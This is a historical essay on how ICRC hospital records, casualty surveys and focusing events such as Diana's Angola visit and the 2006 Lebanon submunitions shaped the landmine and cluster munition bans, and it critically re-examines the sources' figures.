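# Casualty data and focusing events behind the landmine and cluster munition bans

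## Background: the weapons, the earlier law and the idea of a focusing event

Two treaties ban weapons that keep killing and injuring people after fighting ends. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty, covers anti-personnel mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions covers bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over an area. Neither ban looked likely at the start of the 1990s. According to Rutherford's *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000), all states still agreed in 1994 that landmines were legal, yet more than 120 of them signed a ban in December 1997.

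Why these governments acted is disputed. Hospital records and casualty surveys were part of the reason, because they turned scattered injuries into figures that officials could argue about. Two widely publicized episodes may also have contributed. Diana, Princess of Wales, visited Angola in January 1997, and Israel's bombardment left unexploded submunitions across southern Lebanon in 2006.

### How the weapons work

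An anti-personnel mine is an explosive device that goes off when a person comes near it or touches it. Armies first used these mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the larger anti-tank mines, and also to guard positions or steer attackers into the line of fire. Hundreds of models exist, but according to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, only about 50 turn up in significant numbers in the affected countries.

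A blast mine is a small flat cylinder, typically 60 to 140 millimetres across, which soldiers often bury. It explodes when someone steps on it, and the blast itself causes the injuries. A fragmentation mine throws out metal instead. *What is a mine?*, a guide from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), describes a directional type, which soldiers point towards the enemy's likely approach, and a bounding type, which jumps into the air before it bursts. A tripwire can trigger either. Someone who stands on a buried blast mine usually loses the foot or leg and suffers severe injuries to the other leg, the genitals and the arms. The medical article *Antipersonnel mines* explains that these victims live long enough to reach a hospital only because the worst injuries are to the limbs. Fragments can strike any part of the body and may kill at once.

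A mine can stay active for decades, and a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can. The problem grew from the 1970s because manufacturers made mines cheaper, and also smaller and largely of plastic, so they were harder to find. It also grew because aircraft and artillery could scatter them.

A cluster munition is a container, dropped by aircraft or fired by artillery, that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of submunitions, also called bomblets, over a wide area. Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, gives the example of a French 155-millimetre shell that held 63 submunitions and covered 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, roughly one and a half to two and a half football pitches. Commanders value that spread for attacking airfields, missile sites and targets that are moving or whose exact position they do not know.

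The danger after a war comes mostly from submunitions that fail to explode. Manufacturers and armed forces typically gave failure rates of 5 to 20 percent under test conditions, and rates in combat were higher, according to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* (2008). Human Rights Watch campaigned to restrict the weapon, but the test figures come from its producers and users. At those test rates, a thousand shells of 63 submunitions each would leave roughly 3,000 to 13,000 duds on the ground. Many duds explode at the slightest touch or movement, so a field full of them is in practice a minefield.

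A mine that injures someone years after a war has worked as designed, whereas a dud has malfunctioned. This difference shaped the later debate because it let governments argue that better engineering would solve the problem of duds.

### The law before the bans

General rules on weapons long predate both treaties. Sandoz (2010), in *Convention of 10 October 1980 on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use*, traces them to the Declaration of St Petersburg of 1868. In it, states accepted that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's armed forces, and that weapons which uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men exceed that object. Lawyers now call this the rule against unnecessary suffering.

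The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians at all times, and forbids attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality makes an attack on a lawful target illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". States set out both rules in Protocol I of 1977, an addition to the Geneva Conventions. Much of the protocol is also customary law, which binds even states that never joined it.

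Mines and cluster munitions were not already illegal, mostly because distinction and proportionality govern how a commander uses a weapon. An officer who lays mines in front of a military post is aiming at soldiers, and on a narrow reading the act is not indiscriminate even if a child walks there five years later. How far proportionality covers such delayed harm was unsettled for a long time. A conference of states that included Israel and the United States did not formally recognise the foreseeable effects of unexploded weapons on civilians as a factor in judging proportionality until November 2006.

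The rule against unnecessary suffering does concern the weapon itself. A group of doctors proposed objective criteria for applying it, including permanent disability and virtually inevitable death in the field. Sandoz notes that states never adopted these criteria internationally, and that no recognised authority exists to decide whether a new weapon breaks the rule. The lawyer Bonnie Docherty, who documented the damage in Lebanon for Human Rights Watch, judged that existing law had failed to prevent the harm of cluster munitions from Vietnam to Lebanon.

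Attempts to write more specific rules go back to the 1950s, when the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral Geneva body that treats war wounded and promotes the law of war, drafted limits on weapons whose effects escape their users' control, including landmines. The draft got too little support from governments to become a treaty (Mathews 2001, *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*). The war in Indochina revived the idea. In 1974 seven states, including Egypt, Mexico, Norway and Sweden, proposed banning or restricting a list of weapons that included anti-personnel mines and fragmentation weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and their larger allies either opposed limits on high-technology weapons or wanted to move the talks to a disarmament forum.

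At expert meetings in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, some participants pressed for total bans. Others thought bans were unachievable but restrictions on use were worth having. The ICRC, which would call for a landmine ban twenty years later, agreed with the second group. Its vice-president, Jean Pictet, preferred minor results that everyone accepted to projects that "look dazzling on paper" but prove worthless in practice.

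The outcome was the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), known as the CCW. The convention is a framework with rules on joining, amending and leaving it. The restrictions are in separate protocols, of which a state had to accept at least two. The original three dealt with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, with mines and booby-traps, and with incendiary weapons. There was no protocol on cluster munitions. *The CCW and the history of controlling conventional weapons* (Moyes, 2021), which introduces a history by a participant in the talks, attributes such outcomes to pressure from militarised states.

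Protocol II, the mines protocol, restricted the use of mines but did not ban them. In the ICRC's edition, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980) barred states from directing mines at civilians or placing them indiscriminately. States could still lay mines by hand in a town or village away from ground fighting if the mines were on or close to an enemy military objective, or if the states took measures to protect civilians, such as fences or warning signs. They had to record "pre-planned" minefields but only to "endeavour" to record others. They could scatter mines from aircraft or by artillery only in areas containing military objectives, and they had either to record the mines' location accurately or to fit each mine with a mechanism that would make it harmless in time. The protocol did not require them to clear their mines afterwards, and producing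 and selling mines remained lawful.

The largest gap in the CCW was civil war. In 1980 it covered only wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, a limit that governments defended with arguments about sovereignty that Sandoz finds unconvincing. Most wars are internal, and Rutherford observed in 2000 that the three countries with the most mine-disabled people were all emerging from decades of internal conflict. The members extended the mines protocol to civil wars in 1996 and the other protocols in 2001 (ICRC 2023). The 2001 amendment, which states have to join separately, entered into force in 2004, according to the UN disarmament office, UNODA.

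Mathews attributes the failure of Protocol II to low membership (29 states by the end of 1991), the lack of any procedure for checking compliance, and mines becoming cheap and plentiful just as the treaty took effect, rather than to the protocol's wording. On that view, wider membership and better enforcement might have been enough. But Sandoz points out that while some uses and all production remain legal, an inspector who finds a mine can hardly show that someone used it illegally. This became one of the main arguments for a complete ban.

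The CCW's members also worked by consensus, although the 1980 text doesn't require it. Article 8 provides only that states adopt amendments and new protocols "in the same manner" as the originals, and negotiators had settled weapons questions by consensus since the 1970s. This made sense because a limit on weapons works best when nearly everyone accepts it. But some states, Sandoz writes, demanded major concessions before joining the consensus and then failed to ratify the result. Dissatisfied governments went outside the CCW twice, first after the review of 1995 to 1996 stopped short of banning mines, and again in November 2006, when Norway responded to the CCW's inertia on cluster munitions by announcing its own conference, according to the Acronym Institute.

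### Moratorium, national ban and treaty

A government that did not want to wait for other states could restrict its own forces. The main kinds of restriction differ in whom they bind and what it takes to undo them.

| Form of limit | Whom it binds | How it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The state that declares it | The government lifts it | Norway, on using cluster munitions, June 2006 |
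| National ban | The state that enacts it, and usually people and companies under its law | Lawmakers repeal or amend the law | Belgium, on anti-personnel mines, March 1995 |
| Treaty | Every state that joins, in its dealings with the others | Each state withdraws on the treaty's own terms, and the rest stay bound | The CCW, with one year's notice |

Belgium passed the first national ban on anti-personnel mines in 1995 and the first on cluster munitions in February 2006. Laws of this kind are harder to reverse than a minister's announcement, but they don't change other countries' arsenals. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, but those states take on an obligation to other governments and can leave only publicly and after a delay. A state that renounces the CCW stays bound for a year or, if it is at war when the year ends, until the conflict or occupation is over.

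### Indicators and focusing events

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the best-known account in political science of how problems of this kind come to a government's attention. Kingdon interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, and that policy can change when someone joins them during a brief window of opportunity. Sometimes the window opens because of an indicator, a number such as a crime rate or casualty count that shows a problem building up. But officials often don't respond to numbers, and Kingdon thought that problems then need a push from a focusing event, which could be a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policy maker's personal experience.

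Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the idea. It defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of it, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and to policy makers at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention they will draw. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), a conference draft marked as work in progress, proposes dropping symbols and personal experience from the definition. It also treats focusing events as things that the main actors cannot plan for their own advantage.

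Diana's visit to Angola was not a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because it harmed nobody and its organisers planned it. Kingdon would have counted it as a symbol, but he thought symbols mostly reinforce something already taking place. The submunitions in southern Lebanon fit Birkland's definition well.

Mine injuries in general are not a focusing event. They happen a few at a time, over years, in many countries, and somebody has to count them before a government can see them as one problem. However, the boundary between sudden events and gradual ones is not sharp. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points to the swine influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when case numbers climbed within months and had much the same effect as a sudden shock.

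DeLeo and colleagues report from earlier research that a single event tends not to open a policy window; experience accumulates until one opens. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress, which then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Much of an event's effect depends on organised groups. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after natural disasters and industrial accidents these groups often tried either to widen the issue or to contain it. Most of this research concerns domestic politics, much of it in the United States. The theory may apply only in part to treaties, which require action by many governments with their own agendas.

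### How to test a claim about an event

Birkland concedes that his theory works only in hindsight, because an observer learns how much an event mattered by watching its effects. This can make the argument circular, since anyone who picks out events because treaties followed them will conclude that events produce treaties. A claim that an event caused a ban therefore has to pass some checks.

One way to judge a focusing event's influence is to establish what was already under way. Belgium's ban on cluster munitions and Norway's moratorium both came before the war in Lebanon began in July 2006, so the war cannot explain them. For mines, Rutherford offers a rival explanation that does not depend on a single event. He argues that non-governmental organisations put the subject on the international agenda through striking statistics and victims' stories, and he quotes a Canadian official as saying,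 in effect, that arms control negotiators had little else to distract them at the time. If he is right, an event in 1997 could at most have sped up a campaign that was already succeeding or brought in a reluctant government.

The next step is to check what changed after the event and who changed it. Newspaper coverage is weak evidence, as the American school shootings show. A dated decision, such as a minister's change of position, a vote or a new negotiating mandate, is much better evidence if there is some sign that the event influenced it. Birkland looked for effects within two years, which is a reasonable limit because other causes become harder to rule out over time.

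In 1991 the United States and its allies released about 20 million submunitions in Iraq, five times the 4 million that Human Rights Watch reports for Lebanon in 2006, though over a country more than forty times as large. No treaty on cluster munitions followed for seventeen years. This suggests that large-scale use alone is not enough to produce a ban. The comparison does not establish which other differences mattered, because by 2006 there was also a mine treaty to use as a model and a coalition of campaigners who knew how to get one.

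## Red Cross surgeons turn mine injuries into data, 1989 to 1993

Much of the early evidence on mine casualties came from surgeons who needed it for their own work. Around 1990 the ICRC ran 13 hospitals for the war wounded in Asia and Africa, which received patients from first aid posts near the fighting. National Red Cross societies lent the surgeons for three or six months at a time. Many were unprepared for the first mine injuries they saw and found little to read on the subject. Coupland and Russbach (1994), in *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines*, complained that military doctors either left these injuries out of their publications or treated them purely as combat casualties. They thought the humanitarian problem might have come to light sooner if those doctors had looked beyond the army.

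Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon, first wrote about surgical technique. A 1989 article covered how to preserve a stump of the shin bone when amputating a leg after a mine injury, and Coupland's manual *Amputation for war wounds* (1992) passed the ICRC's experience on to other doctors. The length of the stump could decide whether a patient would ever work again and support a family. Meanwhile, the surgeons had noticed that mine patients fell into a few groups, depending on how they had encountered the mine. Coupland and Adriaan Korver, an ICRC medical coordinator, reviewed the hospital files to measure the differences.

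### The study of 757 patients

In *Injuries from antipersonnel mines* (*BMJ*, 1991), Coupland and Korver reviewed the records of all patients admitted with mine injuries to two ICRC hospitals over a calendar year. Hospital A had 276 and hospital B had 481. The article does not name the hospitals because of the ICRC's neutrality. For each patient, Coupland and Korver noted age, sex, the delay before admission, the parts of the body injured, any limb lost to the explosion or surgery, other disabilities, the number of trips to the operating theatre, the units of blood given, and whether the patient died. They left out patients who had discharged themselves against medical advice.

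The surgeons then sorted the patients by cause. Some had stepped on a buried mine, and others had fragment wounds from a mine that went off nearby. A small group had hand and face injuries from handling a mine, for instance while laying it, defusing it or playing with it.

Phrases in the notes such as "stood on a mine" usually established how a patient had been injured. Otherwise Coupland and Korver relied on the operating notes and body diagrams where staff had marked the wounds. In those cases the method was partly circular, since they inferred the cause from the injuries and then described the injuries typical of that cause. They didn't report how many patients they classified this way. Almost a fifth of the records were too incomplete or ambiguous to classify.

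| | Stood on a buried mine | Hit by fragments | Handled a mine | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 201 | 369 | 41 | 146 or 149 |
| Average operations per patient | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Patients given blood | 151 | 51 | 5 | 23 |
| Average units of blood | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Feet or legs lost | 210 | 22 | 1 | 19 |
| Hands or arms lost | 12 | 14 | 39 | 19 |

(The article gives two different totals for the unclear group. Only 146 makes the columns add up to 757.)

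People who had stood on a mine were about a quarter of the patients but had roughly 40 percent of the operations. Three quarters of them needed a transfusion. The average amounts of blood must cover only patients who received some, because otherwise the five people given blood after handling a mine would have needed about 25 units each. On that reading, the two hospitals used about 876 units on mine injuries, about 70 percent of it for people who had stood on a mine.

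These patients needed so many operations partly because surgeons had to treat both legs. The explosions had already taken off 186 feet or legs. Another 156 legs were injured but still attached, and surgeons later amputated 24 of them, or 15 percent, compared with 5 percent among patients hit by fragments. People who had handled a mine usually lost all or part of a hand.

Coupland and Korver's own figures contradict their claim that someone who stands on a mine is "usually a bilateral amputee". They counted 210 lost feet and legs among 201 patients and reported that every patient lost at least one, which would mean only nine lost both. In a larger set of ICRC figures from a few years later, 1,284 mine patients lost one leg to surgery and 110 lost both.

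Fifty-nine patients, about 8 percent, had eye injuries, including 10 of the 41 who had been handling a mine. The data on these injuries were weaker because the hospitals referred penetrating eye injuries to other agencies, so Coupland and Korver could not establish how many of these patients permanently lost their sight. In their experience, many victims lost one eye and had some damage to the other, while a minority went completely blind. They also believed that the records missed many cases of nerve damage, and that the amputation count was slightly low because most patients who discharged themselves did so to avoid an amputation, some of them preferring to die.

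The study's stated purpose was to help doctors understand the treatment and the plight of the victims, and it contained nothing about banning mines. Its most practical result was a benchmark for any hospital that expected such patients. It also showed that the injuries were predictable. The two hospitals served different conflicts, but in both, about a quarter of the patients had stood on a mine and about half had fragment wounds.

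### Counting civilians without asking

ICRC hospitals did not ask patients whether they were fighters. *Predicting surgical resource consumption and in-hospital mortality in resource-scarce conflict settings*, a later study of ICRC patients in Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, describes the same practice. Without this information, Coupland and Korver used age and sex as a proxy, counting all women, boys under 16 and men over 50 as non-combatants. They in effect treated every man between those ages as a possible fighter.

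The table lists 20 women, 10 men over 50 and 7 children at hospital A, or 37 of 276 patients (13 percent). The text's figure of 30 omits the children. Twelve of the hospital's non-combatants arrived within a single day, after an incident connected with smuggling. Hospital B had 12 women, 77 men over 50 and 55 children, or 144 of 481 patients (30 percent). The combined share for both hospitals is 24 percent.

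The proxy misses every civilian man of fighting age, so a 30-year-old who steps on a mine in his own field counts as a combatant. It also wrongly counts as civilians the women, boys and older men who fight. In *Effect of Conventional Weapons on Civilian Injuries*, Coupland and Samnegaard (1999) applied almost the same rule to a much larger set of ICRC patients and judged that civilian men between 16 and 49 probably outnumbered the women, boys and older men who were fighters. If so, the true civilian share was higher than any of these figures.

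How much higher depends on the place. At a hospital in northern Iraq whose records did distinguish civilians, *Landmine injuries at the Emergency Management Center in Erbil, Iraq* reports that about 97 percent of 285 mine patients were civilians. Yet 95 percent were male, and half of all the patients were between 19 and 35. The published age groups don't match the ICRC's exactly, but they show that its proxy would have counted between 14 and 53 percent of these patients as civilians. Erbil is an extreme case, and near an active front more of the young men would have been soldiers.

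In the 1990s people often repeated that 80 percent or more of mine victims were civilians. The 1991 study can neither confirm nor refute this, because it has no information about who the men aged 16 to 50 were. For the claim to be true, about 71 percent of these men at hospital B (241 of 337) and 77 percent at hospital A would have to have been civilians. The ICRC's own doctors were wary of such claims. *Antipersonnel landmines* (Giannou 1997), written when its author was medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign for a ban, includes "Most victims are civilians" in a short list of fictions about mines.

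Coupland and Korver thought that the number of injured children lent support to rumours that fighters made children walk ahead of them where they suspected mines. They also suggested that some children had picked up mines dropped from aircraft. Seven of the 24 patients at hospital B who had been handling a mine were children, which fits the second explanation. The hospital figures do not show how children came to be in minefields, so they are not evidence for or against the rumour.

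### Who reached the hospital

Only six of the 757 patients, less than 1 percent, died in hospital, but mines killed a far larger share of their victims. Staff recorded the delay between injury and arrival for 733 patients, of whom 81 arrived within six hours and 213 took more than a day. Coupland and Korver took the low death rate as confirmation that the most seriously injured never arrived. Doctors call this natural triage. A later study of ICRC records, *Using the Red Cross wound classification to predict treatment needs in children*, offers it as a possible reason for the low hospital mortality among wounded children.

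People with light injuries were missing as well, because they often made do with treatment near home. Others could not reach a hospital or could not pay. *Antipersonnel mines* describes journeys that took days or even weeks in most of the affected countries, and that were possible only for those who could afford them. Coupland and Korver also suspected that people were slower to bring wounded civilians, especially women, to the first aid posts than to bring wounded fighters. The ICRC's patients were therefore mostly people who had some means of transport and whose injuries were serious but survivable for several hours.

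Hospital mortality certainly understates how deadly mines are, because it leaves out victims who died before reaching a hospital. The comparison between types of mine is also misleading. In the hospital files, fragment wounds look milder than the injuries of people who stood on a mine, but bounding mines, which scatter fragments, kill practically everyone who triggers them. Many of the fragment patients were probably bystanders or had set off a less powerful device. When ICRC doctors called the wounds from buried mines the most severe, they meant the most severe among wounds that a victim might survive.

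The effect on the averages for surgery and blood is harder to judge. People who died on the way would have needed a great deal of both, and the lightly injured very little, so their absence could have raised or lowered the averages. If women were underrepresented among hospital patients, that would be a second reason, besides the proxy, that the non-combatant share was too low.

None of this undermines the finding that someone who survives stepping on a buried mine will almost certainly lose a foot or leg and need repeated surgery. But the admissions cannot be used to estimate how many people mines injured, because the ICRC could only guess what share of victims its hospitals treated. Coupland and Russbach thought that probably less than 10 percent of Afghan mine victims reached its hospitals.

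### The wound database

Going through old files by hand was slow, and by the time the *BMJ* article appeared the ICRC was already collecting similar information routinely. Coupland and Russbach date its wound database to July 1990, though Coupland and Samnegaard later gave January 1991. Staff filled in a form for each wounded patient who died or left the surgical wards, recording age, sex, cause of injury and the time taken to reach the hospital. The database was originally administrative, meant to give headquarters an idea of what the hospitals were doing.

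By 1994 the database held records of 17,414 patients from five hospitals that treated people wounded in the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan. Detailed data were available for 3,264 people injured by anti-personnel mines. Surgeons had amputated one leg in 39 percent of these cases and both legs in 3 percent. Based on age and sex, an estimated 32 percent were non-combatants.

Continuous records could reveal changes over time. After Afghanistan's communist government fell in April 1992, refugees began to go home and other people moved around the country. Mine injuries at the ICRC hospitals on the Pakistani side of the border then rose markedly. Many of these people were moving because the fighting in their area had eased, so the rise illustrated more directly than a total could that mines remain dangerous after fighting subsides. But the ICRC opened and closed hospitals as needs changed,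 which weakens such series. It stopped admissions in Peshawar in March 1993 and sent patients to Jalalabad, inside Afghanistan, where mines accounted for up to 55 percent of those injured by weapons.

Coupland and Samnegaard acknowledged that nobody had independently checked the database, that some patients did not know what had injured them, and that others lied about the cause to gain admission.

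Coupland and Russbach put hospital deaths among the 3,264 mine patients at "3.8% (143 patients)", but 143 deaths would be 4.4 percent and 3.8 percent would be 124 deaths, so at least one figure is wrong. Their other percentages match their counts, so the wrong figure probably came from a different version of the data. A later analysis of the same database gives 121 deaths among 3,028 mine patients who arrived within a day of their injury, or 4.0 percent, so a rate of about 4 percent seems reliable. That is five times the rate in the 1991 study, even though the same organisation ran the hospitals. Differences in how quickly patients arrived could explain much of the gap, which is another reason not to treat hospital mortality as a property of the weapon.

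Coupland's later analysis, *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (January 1998), also compares death rates by weapon. Among patients who reached a hospital within a day, 4.6 percent of those with bullet wounds died, as did 4.0 percent of those with fragment wounds from shells, bombs and grenades. The differences between these rates and the death rate for mine injuries were not statistically significant.

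Mine injuries required much more blood than other war wounds. In *Transfusion requirements for the management of war wounded* (1992), Eshaya-Chauvin and Coupland calculated that ICRC hospitals used 103.2 units of blood for every 100 patients with mine injuries, and 44.9 for every 100 wounded patients overall. The second figure includes the mine patients, so the gap between mines and other weapons was wider still. The first figure is roughly consistent with the 1991 study, in which 757 patients received 876 units, or about 116 per 100. Blood was scarce in these places, and a hospital without a proper laboratory could infect its patients with hepatitis B or HIV through transfusions.

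Coupland and Samnegaard reanalysed the database in 1999, when it included 4,686 mine patients, some injured by anti-tank mines. They separately analysed people who reached the ICRC's hospital in Kabul within six hours of injury while rebel forces were besieging the city. Residents normally got there within an hour, but the besieging fighters had to come through first aid posts outside the city and rarely arrived within six, so the time limit selected mostly Kabul residents. For this group, the proxy gives a very different result.

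| Patients with mine injuries | Number | Women, boys and older men | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (Coupland and Korver) | 276 | 37 | 13% |
| Hospital B (Coupland and Korver) | 481 | 144 | 30% |
| Wound database (Coupland and Russbach) | 3,264 | 1,057 | 32% |
| Wound database to July 1998 (Coupland and Samnegaard) | 4,686 | 1,445 | 31% |
| Kabul, arrived within six hours (Coupland and Samnegaard) | 476 | 262 | 55% |

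The rows overlap because the 4,686 patients include those from Kabul and probably many of the 3,264. Even so, the spread from 13 to 55 percent shows how much the result depended on where a hospital was and who could reach it. In Kabul, more than half of the mine patients were civilians, even by a measure that undercounts civilians.

Mines were not exceptional on this measure either. Across the whole database, 31 percent of people injured by mines met the proxy for civilians, compared with 34 percent for shells, bombs and mortars and 19 percent for bullets. Mine casualties were clearly more likely to be civilians than people with bullet wounds, but about as likely as casualties of bombardment, which was and remains legal when it respects distinction and proportionality. The campaigners' main complaint was that minefields keep injuring people after a war ends and the shelling stops, and the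 hospital data do not cover those years.

The strongest argument to come out of the data was about the design of mines and did not depend on counting civilians. In the 1998 article, Coupland distinguished the effects of a weapon's design from the effects of how people use it. Where a bullet hits the body depends largely on who is shooting and why, but a buried mine that goes off under a foot takes off the foot or leg, no matter who laid it or who steps on it. The user's choices affect only how many people are injured this way, and which ones. Patients who had stood on a mine needed an average of 4.6 operations in the 1991 study, compared with three or fewer for patients wounded by other conventional weapons.

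This connected the surgeons' records to the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers. Coupland thought the attention to civilians, though important, had led people to forget that soldiers had a claim too. The doctors' criteria for applying the rule came partly from this database. One of them, a hospital death rate above 5 percent, fits mines less well than it seems to. The death rate for mine patients as a whole was below 5 percent. It was 6.2 percent for those who lost a limb, but they are by definition the worst injured, and Coupland didn't compare them with the patients who had the worst bullet wounds. The argument from permanent disability is much better supported.

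### The Montreux symposium, April 1993

The surgeons' own testimony moved the ICRC before the records did. According to the ICRC's introductory statement *Mines*, its surgeons had been reporting for some time that mines caused some of the worst injuries they saw, and its Medical Division decided that the problem needed study from every relevant angle. This led to a symposium in Montreux, Switzerland, in April 1993. It is the best evidence that medical experience influenced policy in these years, because the ICRC itself gave that experience as the reason for a decision that can be dated. The ICRC also made a film for the symposium, *Anti-personnel mines* (1993), in which its president appears alongside several of its doctors.

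About 60 people attended, including military officers, diplomats, lawyers, surgeons, weapons specialists and mine clearers. The ICRC had also invited manufacturers, but they did not reply. Participants received 25 expert reports beforehand and split into six working groups. In August the ICRC sent the full report to all governments.

The experts concluded that those who made and laid the mines took no responsibility for clearing them or caring for the people they disabled. Finding and removing a mine cost about 100 times as much as buying and laying one. Irregular forces, who used mines widely, did not consider themselves bound by the international rules. The participants called for immediate measures to limit the production, supply and use of anti-personnel mines. They also wanted it established who should pay for the victims' care, and proposed an international compensation fund to which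 manufacturers, sellers and governments might contribute.

The symposium's participants did not agree on a ban. According to the summary that the ICRC (1994) prepared for the review of the CCW, they generally felt that prohibiting all anti-personnel mines would be the best solution, partly because a total prohibition is easier to control than a set of restrictions. But a number of them thought it unrealistic, because well over 100 million mines probably existed already, the trade was secretive, and governments would agree only if their armed forces did. The military experts found it hard to imagine operations without anti-personnel mines. Participants asked for a wider military opinion on whether the mines were essential, and the ICRC later studied that question itself.

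As a compromise, some participants favoured banning only mines that could not destroy themselves after a set time. Self-destruct mechanisms existed, but about 10 percent failed. Participants hoped that manufacturers could lower this rate. Simpler mines made by guerrilla groups would not have the mechanisms.

The participants also concluded that armed groups in modern wars did not always lay mines for military purposes, and had used them to terrorise civilians or to ruin a region's economy. This was among the most serious charges against the weapon, but the participants acknowledged "a lack of objective data" to support it. The ICRC's hospitals could not provide that data, because surgeons recorded details of the wound and the patient, but not who had laid the mine or why.

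Some of the symposium's other claims were less careful. The ICRC's summary states that most mine victims were non-combatants, especially women, children and agricultural workers. In the ICRC's own database, women, boys and older men made up about a third of victims. Both could be true if enough of the remaining men were farmers rather than fighters, but the hospitals had not recorded anyone's occupation. The summary also gives a worldwide figure of 800 deaths a month, which no group of hospitals could have supplied, and an estimate that clearing Afghanistan at the current rate would take 4,300 years. In 1997 Coupland put it at "hundreds of years". Both estimates imply that clearance was hopelessly slow, but they differ by a factor of at least four, which suggests that neither rested on a good survey of the minefields.

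Afterwards the ICRC noted that several governments had declared moratoria on exporting mines, that the United Nations had created a fund for clearance, and that states would discuss tighter restrictions in 1994. It attributed this progress broadly to people who had been trying to interest governments in the problem. The Montreux symposium can't have prompted the first moratoria, because some were already in place when the participants discussed them. The United States only extended its existing one, for three years. Campaigning groups had also begun to organise before the symposium. The ICRC contributed a medical description of the injuries that officials could not easily dismiss, and gave every government a report. There were still hardly any reliable figures on the consequences outside the operating theatre. Coupland and Russbach reported that the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation,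 which was coordinating the campaign for a ban, had undertaken a study in four countries to collect some.

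## Surveys and disputed global numbers, 1991 to 1998

Surgeons could count only the patients who reached them, so investigators had to go to the mined areas to ask about everyone else. Two American human rights groups made an early attempt in Cambodia. Asia Watch (the Asian branch of Human Rights Watch) and Physicians for Human Rights, which uses medical expertise to document abuses, published *The Coward's War* in September 1991, as displaced Cambodians were preparing to go home from the Thai border. They reported that all the warring factions had used mines and that the 1980 protocol had done too little to protect civilians, and they urged that mine clearance begin before more people were hurt.

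The report's best-known figure is one Cambodian in 236, and later accounts disagree about what it counts. Physicians for Human Rights has described it as the share of Cambodians injured by a mine. The Deseret News (1995) described it as the share who had lost a limb, which is almost certainly right. The Los Angeles Times (1992) gave the findings as 30,000 amputees inside Cambodia and another 5,000 to 6,000 in the border camps. The upper total of 36,000 is one in 236 of the population of 8.5 million that Rutherford gives. The figure therefore leaves out everyone who died and every survivor who kept all their limbs.

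It may also include people whom mines did not injure. The newspaper wrote simply of people with amputated arms and legs, whereas Physicians for Human Rights' *Cambodia* attributes some 35,000 amputations to mines. Rutherford cites a 1998–99 count of 24,000 people who had survived a mine injury and more than 14,000 who had died. That is fewer survivors than there were amputees in 1991, despite several more years of injuries. Either some of the earlier amputees had lost their limbs in other ways or the later count missed people.

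The 1991 report also called for a comprehensive ban. Physicians for Human Rights presents this as the first such call, but Rutherford found that the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children had already asked the US Senate for a ban in January 1991, while testifying about mine survivors in the Cambodian border camps. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights were among the six groups that launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. Much of the early evidence from outside the hospitals came from people who were also asking governments to act on it.

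### Two household surveys

The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, another founder of the ICBL, and some 20 other organisations helped pay for a much larger study. In *Social cost of land mines in four countries*, Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes (1995) reported on interviews with 32,904 households, with 174,489 members, in 206 communities in Afghanistan, Bosnia, Cambodia and Mozambique between May 1994 and March 1995. At each site, teams of five to eight interviewers went from one household to the next until they had filled their quota. They asked about injuries and deaths, lost animals, abandoned land, food and debt. They also asked local informants about farming and prices, and held group discussions with people disabled by mines.

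Because the interviewers surveyed households instead of patients, they could calculate the rate of victims in the population. They found 2,100 victims, or about 12 per 1,000 people, and 6 percent of households had at least one. One victim in three had died in the explosion. In parts of Afghanistan, 22 percent of households had a victim.

Physicians for Human Rights sent a medical team to Mozambique in March 1994 for a similar survey in Manica province and in Metuchira, a sub-district of Sofala province. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues published the results in the *Lancet* on 16 September 1995, the same day that Andersson's article appeared in the *BMJ*, and Community Eye Health's *News and notices* (1997) reprinted the summary. They found 8.1 casualties per 1,000 living people in Manica and 16.7 in Metuchira, several times what hospital data had suggested. Metuchira had about twice Manica's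 casualty rate but fewer amputees per 1,000 people (2.3 against 3.2), so ranking the two places by amputees, the easiest casualties to count, would have put them in the wrong order.

The surveys and the ICRC's records describe noticeably different groups of victims.

| | ICRC surgical database (Coupland) | ICRC register of incidents, 1995–96 (Coupland) | Four countries (Andersson and colleagues) | Manica and Metuchira (Ascherio and colleagues) |
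|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | About 4%, in hospital | 17% | One third | 48% |
| Under 15 | 20% | Not given | About 10% | 7% |
| Women | 7% | Not given | Few, but about a quarter in Mozambique | 16% |
| Civilians | Not recorded | 43% | Not given | 68% |

(The ICRC figures for age, sex and the register come from Coupland, in *Assistance for Victims of Anti-personnel Mines*, 1997.)

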